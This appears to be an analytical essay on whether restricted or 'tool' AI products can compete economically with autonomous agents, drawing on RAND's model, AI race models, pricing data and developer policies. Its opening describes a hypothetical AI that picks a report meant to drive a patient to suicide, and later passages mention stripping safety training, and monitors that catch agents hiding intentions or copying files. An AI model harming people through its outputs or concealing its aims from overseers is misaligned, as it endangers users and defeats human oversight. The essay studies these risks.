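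A discussion under Karnofsky's post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, includes the example of a program that looks for a cure and predicts how the patient will react to each possible report. It selects a report so frightening that the patient commits suicide, which also ends the disease. The reply was that a true tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. Removing a program's ability to act is therefore not enough, because it can also affect the world through its readers. Bengio's Scientist AI later attempted the same separation with a rule that the effects of answers must not influence training.

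### Gwern's two claims

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents even if they are safe. His first claim is about speed. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, then however fast the machine becomes, the whole process can speed up by at most

1 / h

If a human trader accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster machines can at most double the firm's speed. As the machines improve, the trader accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing the trader.

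People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

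Gwern's second claim is that agents learn better than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

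That last argument compares the best systems anyone could build, and leaves out what they cost and how much damage their mistakes do. Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices inside the computer, such as which parts of a sentence to concentrate on. A program can make all of those choices and still let a doctor decide whether to prescribe the drug. The second claim is therefore a serious problem for a tool that makes no choices of its own, but much less serious for tool AI if the term means a system that leaves decisions and actions to people. The first claim applies to both kinds of tool.

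Training may blur the difference between advisory AI and agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies make them more agentic because customers want it. If so, an advisory product will usually be an agent with its permissions removed, and customers will know that a more useful version is possible.

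### RAND's estimate of what agents are worth

In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the size of the advantage. He modelled an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme forms. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace any worker and people can make more agents by adding computing power.

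The difference appears in the equations for output, Y:

Tool World: Y = Kᵅ (A·H)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ (A·(H + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people. H grows by less than 1% a year in both worlds, but N can grow as fast as companies buy hardware and hardware prices fall.

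Agents also do research, which raises A. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while each agent does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. An economy therefore needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate, and only Agent World can supply them in large numbers.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

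| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size of economy in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs in which growth exploded pull that average up a long way. At the median growth rates, the ratio would be

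(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65

so in a typical run agents make the economy about 65% larger, not 260% larger. That is still an enormous prize, and a government that gave it up would come under great pressure to change its mind.

But the model's assumptions strongly disfavor tools. It is built so that the number of people limits Tool World, as Sytsma acknowledges. AI also raises output there only by helping researchers find new ideas, so an accountant with an excellent AI assistant completes no more work than before. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% on various tasks. If they made every worker 25% more productive, output would rise by 16% at once under the model's first equation, compared with the 3% that Tool World gains in 20 years.

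Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by only around 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The 2% is not the probability that tools would win, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose and on his assumption that an agent is at least as productive as an average worker. He notes that existing systems may be less productive than that. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support, and the highest value in his range for this is a thousand times the lowest.

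In the model, growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and rose sharply once they made up more than 90%. A company choosing software this year therefore loses little of that growth by keeping people in charge. There is much more reason to worry, under this model, about an AI laboratory or a state that hopes to automate research completely.

Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, and asks how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. The answer is 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, with the lower figure for a very cautious planner. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma calls the first range relatively modest given the damage a catastrophe could do. His least cautious planner would need 23% more output in Tool World to be indifferent between Tool World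 and a world with agents. Under the same assumptions about that planner's preferences, a chance of about 10% that agents would immediately destroy the whole economy would also make the planner indifferent.

### What people hand over to agents now

*Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. He also says OpenAI's spending on coding agents for its own staff is soaring. These figures measure hardware capacity and one developer's spending, so they don't show how much of the world's work people have handed over to agents.

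Agents still make enough mistakes that people need to check their work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A buyer who has to check the work anyway gives up less by choosing a product that requires approval.

Nobody seems to have measured how much less useful an agent becomes when a person must approve its actions, but the loss depends on how often the person has to step in. Amazon (2026) reports that its Ergo model takes an average of 14.3 minutes to complete a software task. Suppose each task involves 100 actions, and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each one. Approval then takes almost 17 minutes, longer than Ergo takes to do the task. If the person instead spends five minutes reviewing the finished task, one reviewer can handle 12 tasks an hour instead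 of three or four.

If each task would take an engineer two hours by hand, an engineer who approves every action the AI takes is about seven times as productive, and one who reviews the work once at the end is 24 times as productive. Restricted AI can therefore be far better than no AI and still lose to an agent that nobody checks. Its best market is work where avoiding a bad action is worth more than a few minutes of someone's time. Developers can widen that market by requiring approval only before actions that are hard to undo.

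### What buyers pay extra for

As the best models become more alike, sellers have to compete on other things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard that rates chatbots the way chess players are rated. It concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

Some buyers will pay a lot for control over their data. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of businesses had open-weight models in regular use, mostly for routine and sensitive work. Ergo is free to download, but the smallest official version needs a server that sells for $400,000 to $500,000. In one test, running the model privately cost about twice as much as renting it from Amazon. Firms that run it privately accept a weaker model and a higher bill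 to keep their data on their own machines. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that AI resellers also see demand for models that customers can adapt and whose costs they can control.

This is partly encouraging for substitutes because it shows that the most capable product doesn't always win. But these buyers are paying to protect themselves. A restriction that stops a model from helping an attacker mostly protects other people, so customers have much less reason to pay for it. Private hosting also takes away the developer's control over how people use the model.

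Audits and liability cover could give buyers a selfish reason to choose a safer product. A hospital might pay more for a diagnostic tool if the seller agreed to compensate patients for its errors, or if an insurer charged less for audited software. The surveys and sales figures for Ergo and its rivals do not show how many buyers would pay for audits or liability cover. Aguirre's liability rules would help create a market for safer products by making less safe ones more expensive.

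### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

A seller of restricted AI also has to compete with unrestricted products that keep getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

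*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. A forum analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, found that costs on one coding test halved every 1 to 2.5 months, a fall of at least 30-fold a year, but it had only a short run of data. The table applies these rates to a job that costs $10,000 when a model can first do it.

| Time since a model could first do the job | Cost if it falls 5-fold a year | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year |
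|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2,000 | $770 |
| 2 years | $400 | $59 |
| 3 years | $80 | $5 |

According to Roodman and Bye, the costs of a given level of ability fall fastest when it is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A developer with a restricted frontier model earns the most in that period, and the restrictions also do the most good then, because few other sources offer the same ability.

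These prices are for the cheapest model of any kind, and GPT-5.6 Luna comes from a company that restricts what its models will do. A dangerous ability becomes cheaply available without restrictions only when a less careful developer matches it. The Singapore Consensus put that delay at 3 to 12 months for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly found that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The delay can also grow. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after almost disappearing. If a company withholds an ability to find software flaws, defenders may have about a year to repair the flaws before attackers can download a model with a similar ability.

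Falling prices help restricted products too. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier companies keep cutting the price of a given level of ability while also improving their best models. A bank that needs only last year's level of AI ability to check contracts may soon get it from a monitored service for almost nothing, so it would have little reason to run an open-weight model to save money.

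The price of the AI may also matter less than the cost of checking its work. A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article makes this point, citing retries, testing and the person who signs off the work. Ergo's average task costs $1.41. If an engineer's five-minute review costs $5, the total is $6.41, and making the model 13 times cheaper would cut that total by only about 20%. A restricted product that needed half as much checking would save the buyer more than that price cut. But a criminal who doesn't check for side effects would get nearly the full benefit of the lower price.

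### Ergo and its rivals

Amazon offers Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models that lead the open-weight market. Gupta quotes an Amazon executive who said there was no competitive US open-weight model. The French company Mistral offers a European alternative. Amazon's launch figures, all scored out of 100, compare both with two Chinese models and with Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model.

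| Test | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| Very long coding tasks | 20.5 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 60.1 |
| Science tasks on a computer | 21.3 | 3.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 61.2 |
| Professional work such as reports | 86.2 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 90.8 |

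Open-weight models are already about as good as closed ones for reports and shorter coding tasks. The gap is still wide on long tasks and science, where Fable 5.2 scored even higher than Opus. Developers of restricted models can therefore still offer something that buyers can't download, but mostly in the kind of work that also makes agents dangerous. This advantage may not last long, because Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Amazon's software tasks only about half a year after OpenAI and Anthropic were selling them as leading models.

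Amazon chose these tests and wrote some of them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Amazon Ergo* that Amazon also left out DeepSeek, and reports that Ergo scores 38 points and Kimi 47 on an independent index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ergo takes 14.3 minutes a task to Kimi's 21.7, and costs $1.41 to Kimi's $1.58. A buyer who wants an American model gives up some ability but doesn't pay more.

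Against closed models, the choice depends on what a failure costs. Ergo's price per task is about a tenth of Opus 5.5's, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so Opus costs roughly $13 more. On Amazon's software tasks Opus fails about 20 percentage points less often. The extra money is therefore worth paying if a failure costs more than

$13 / 0.20 = $65

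which is about an hour of an engineer's time. For careful work, the more expensive closed model can easily be the better bargain. For anyone who can make many cheap attempts and ignore the failures, as some attackers can, Ergo is.

Far less is known about safety. Ergo's licence lets people run, retrain and pass on the model as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). Amazon could sue a company that broke the policy, but it can't see what people do with a copy on their own server. Even on hosted services, Amazon is only one of several companies that control access. Two days after the release, nine companies were selling access to Ergo, the cheapest for 10% less than Amazon (*Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

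Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to checking its frontier models for dangerous abilities, using automated tests and experts who try to misuse the models. Such tests can show whether a model is too dangerous to release, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do after users retrain it. Researchers have removed safety training from other models for a few cents.

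A customer who moves from Kimi to Ergo depends on an American company instead of a Chinese one, which may matter a great deal to a defence contractor. The move makes little difference to the risk of misuse if people can strip the safeguards from both models. In the earlier formula, the relative harm s/h would then be close to 1, and Ergo would reduce harm only if nearly all its use replaced other unrestricted models. To find out whether Ergo is safer, an independent tester would have to give Ergo, Kimi and GLM the same tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, first as their developers released them and then after a determined user had retrained them.

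## Whether selling safer AI slows or speeds the building of riskier AI

If many banks, hospitals and software firms buy a restricted AI product, their purchases will affect what developers build next. In the earlier formula, b stands for this effect, measured as the change in future risk that each sale causes. There are good reasons to expect sales to raise that risk in some ways and lower it in others.

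Suppose a company could build an unrestricted agent for $6 billion and earn $10 billion from it. If a safer product already serves 70% of the customers, the agent would earn only $3 billion, and nobody would build it for the sales alone. But the seller of the safer product has the other $7 billion and can show investors that people will pay for AI. The seller could spend that money on the riskier agent anyway, for example to stay ahead of a rival.

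Companies that don't train models also send money to those that do. A start-up whose contract-checking tool runs on another company's model pays that developer for every request. If many developers sell almost identical models, competition will keep prices low and leave little of that payment for research. But the developer can charge more, and has more left for research, if the tool needs the best model on the market.

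### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.2 leads to disaster 80% of the time.

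Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5, and each knows the other's. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and, for now, losing to the rival is also worth 0. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.2. B can then choose 0.29, score 0.21 and win, which gives it a 29% chance of a good outcome instead of none. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety to 0.2. A then wins with a score of 0.5, which B can't beat even with no safety, but the chance of disaster is 80%.

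The race becomes less dangerous if winning matters less. Suppose each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. A can now choose a safety level of 0.4 and score 0.3. To win, B would have to set its safety below 0.2, which would give it a less than 20% chance of a prize worth 1. If B lets A win, it gets a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is at least as good, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

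Cheaper safety has the same effect. If each point of safety costs only half a point of performance, A can choose 0.4 and still score 0.5, which B can't beat. More generally, let L be A's lead, k the performance that each point of safety costs, and e the share of the prize a team loses when its rival wins safely. The winner's safety is then

L / (k·e)

up to a maximum of 1.

| Case | L | k | e | Chance of disaster |
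|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Winning matters half as much | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Safety costs half as much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Winning matters half as much, but B catches up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |

The effect of selling a safer product on the risk of disaster depends on which team sells it. In the last row, the product has satisfied many of the customers both teams were competing for, so winning matters less. But B sold it and used the revenue to halve A's lead, which exactly cancels the benefit. If A had sold it instead and increased its lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster would have fallen to 40%.

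Sales could also attract new teams. If teams' capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1, and k and e are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Rivals can learn about a team's capabilities by buying and testing a product it sells to the public.

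The model has one race, one winner and no customers, whereas real companies sell one system after another, and a company in fourth place can still release something dangerous. The model also doesn't cover how soon anyone will build a powerful AI, so it leaves out the possibility that revenue leads all developers to build it sooner. It is most useful for showing which quantities a safer product would have to change.

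### What customers' money pays for

Anthropic, which sells restricted AI, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so revenue covered about 97% of them. Those expenses include the cost of answering customers' requests, so only part of the money went into new models. But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so customers of the restricted version helped pay for the less restricted one.

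Anthropic's current sales can't pay for what it plans to build. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It is counting on much higher sales and on investors who expect them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's investor prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Losing a few customers would hardly delay its next model when it has that much money. Current sales probably matter more as evidence of demand than as funding.

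The commitments may also create pressure to build more capable systems, since a company that has promised to spend $895 billion needs its revenue to keep growing, and such systems are the most obvious way to achieve that.

The prospectus gives little sign that satisfied customers reduce the return on more powerful AI. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A customer happy with Claude this year can move to a better or cheaper model next year. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Even customers satisfied with a restricted product might give every seller a reason to improve on it.

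These are one company's accounts, and they can't show what Anthropic would have built with fewer customers. Investors might have financed the same models in the expectation of later sales. Still, there is much better evidence that revenue helps pay for frontier development than that satisfied demand discourages it, and no developer appears to have cancelled a riskier system because customers were content with a safer one.

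### Raising standards by competing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He proposes getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks one company's responsible practices spread to others. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can also copy the safety methods that Anthropic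 publishes. In the race model, published methods would lower k for everyone.

Amodei acknowledges a problem with this strategy, which is that being ahead gives a company more influence over its competitors but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices make up for the racing. He also points out that a company in second place can raise standards, which Amodei accepts. The recruits' stories may be misleading, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise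 its safety practices.

There is some evidence that competitors respond. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call to slow down on the day he made it. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But endorsing a slowdown is easy, and these events followed an essay and a serious safety incident at OpenAI, so they don't show that Anthropic's sales contributed.

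A careful company may also stay in the race because it distrusts the others. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first and 60% if a rival does. By its own estimates, that company would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, and if every company thinks this way about itself, none will stop.

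### The November delay

Anthropic slowed down slightly in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from developing capabilities to alignment and related work.

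Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

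Both may be right. A company could lose a lot of sales in six weeks if a rival launches first, even if six weeks hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. The release pause has a more immediate effect on safety, because it keeps new systems from the public until the filters are better. But Anthropic's own staff can still use those systems for research.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its usual cycle. The new outside evaluators may be able to check this. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), but a single morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

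The delay shows that a well-financed seller can be a little cautious, but the October prospectus suggested that it would do little alone. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself and wanted the rest of any slowdown to cover the whole industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July request by AI company employees for help with a slowdown, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A safer product doesn't relieve this pressure unless it also changes what competitors do.

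### What the builders want for themselves

AI companies are now among the most eager users of their own systems. In September, OpenAI announced in its first *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, found that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $550,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In October, the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training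 runs but only 25% of the work on the code that serves models to customers.

Safer consumer products don't meet OpenAI's own demand for agents. OpenAI would want the agents even if it never sold them, because they help it build the next model. The agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks, which suggests that this demand will grow.

OpenAI also wants an automated researcher because it could make advanced AI cheaper, study alignment and help defend important infrastructure. The company says that people still set its research priorities and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. A safer substitute would have to do research well without being able to run the whole process alone. Drexler's separate services and Bengio's Scientist AI are attempts at this, but neither has yet proved competitive with the agents OpenAI already uses.

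Another approach is to directly restrict how AI developers use AI themselves. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period would slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
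|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The first two estimates are medians from Lifland. The last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They attribute the short delays to researchers continuing to work with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

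The proposal would therefore gain much less time than Amodei wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Even if the waits simply added up, they would total 84 days. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

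### Selling weaker chips to China

Governments want advanced AI for military strength and economic growth, and in RAND's model they have a large economic reason to prefer agents to tools. The United States has tried to influence China's demand by selling it a weaker product. In October 2022 it barred exports of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slower versions, including the H800, and the US government barred those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20.

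The H20 has about 15% of the H100's raw computing power, which makes it a weak substitute for it in training large models. But it has more memory than the H100 and can move data in and out of that memory faster, so it is a strong substitute in running models that are already trained.

| Date | US policy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence to export the H20 | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it can't sell |
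| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials question the chip's security and discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers, with 25% going to the government | Critics object that the H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets conditions, including a cap on sales to China at half the US volume | Nvidia says in February that it has earned nothing from the new licences and doesn't know if China will admit the chips |

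US policy on chip exports was still in dispute late in 2026. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while cooperating with China on safety. In November he backed three bills, according to Mowshowitz. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress the kind of say over chip exports that it has over arms sales. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check where exported chips are.

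Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China argue that the sales discourage China from making its own. They say Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will keep writing software for its chips, leaving Huawei, the main Chinese competitor, with fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. Supporters of safer AI products similarly hope that meeting demand will discourage others from building riskier AI.

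Some evidence supports this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, which suggests that the export controls sent business to Chinese makers, though Huang has an obvious interest in the argument. Press reports described DeepSeek struggling to train a model on Huawei's chips and going back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies apparently prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and have more reason to solve the problems with Huawei's when they can't.

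The evidence is stronger against the idea that selling American chips to China slows its own chip industry. China set up a national fund for that industry in 2014, eight years before the main US controls, and added about $47 billion in 2024. It wants chips that no foreign government can withhold, and American chips don't meet that demand because Washington can cancel the export licences. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Chinese officials discouraged purchases, which kept customers for domestic chipmakers.

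Production may also have limited Huawei's sales more than demand did. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips, Huawei can make 200,000 and Nvidia sells 500,000. Huawei still sells every chip it makes, so the replacement share is zero, and China has 700,000 chips instead of 200,000. Nvidia's sales could still slow Huawei in the longer run by keeping programmers used to Nvidia's software.

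Extra chips also help Chinese companies build AI. Gomes treats DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls alone can't stop a country from developing highly capable models. But DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, so R1 is also evidence that a weaker product can help a rival catch up. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

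In the race model, these sales reduce L, the leader's lead. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China has about 15%. But the best Chinese models are usually within a year of the American ones, so the leader has little time to spend on safety. Suppliers of reactor fuel under Atoms for Peace could use it as leverage later, but a chip seller can't easily do the same, because chips keep working after the sales stop.

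### Selling safety itself

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that companies can instead profit from tools that make other people's AI safer. His examples include software that monitors agents, automated attacks that look for a model's weaknesses, and *interpretability* tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the AI Underwriting Company develops standards and insurance.

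Businesses already want to stop their AI agents from leaking secrets or obeying attackers. Hobbhahn thinks some solutions will also work against more serious dangers. For example, a company might buy access controls to stop a dishonest employee from copying its files, and the same controls would obstruct an AI that tried to copy them. A good monitoring system could learn to detect new kinds of failure as they appear. Customers would also give safety researchers money and examples of real failures that the researchers could not easily get elsewhere.

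This market could be large. Hobbhahn says computer security makes up 5% to 10% of the IT market. The same share of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion a year. He also expects that automated safety research could make good use of $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, which a small nonprofit would struggle to afford.

In the race model, these products lower k, because a developer with good monitoring gives up less performance to be safe. They also avoid part of the financing problem, since the seller doesn't have to train a frontier model. AI developers can use them to monitor their own agents, which need it more than most. But like Bengio's guardrail, good monitoring may increase the use of agents, which would bring frontier developers more revenue.

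Hobbhahn accepts that many kinds of safety research would gain nothing from having to make a profit, and that sellers can be drawn towards whatever customers will pay for soonest. Apollo sells monitoring for coding agents, so he has both experience of the idea and a commercial interest in it. A bank will pay for a monitor that catches an agent deleting the wrong files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that catches an agent hiding its intentions from the laboratory that trained it. Hobbhahn's argument depends on the same product doing both.
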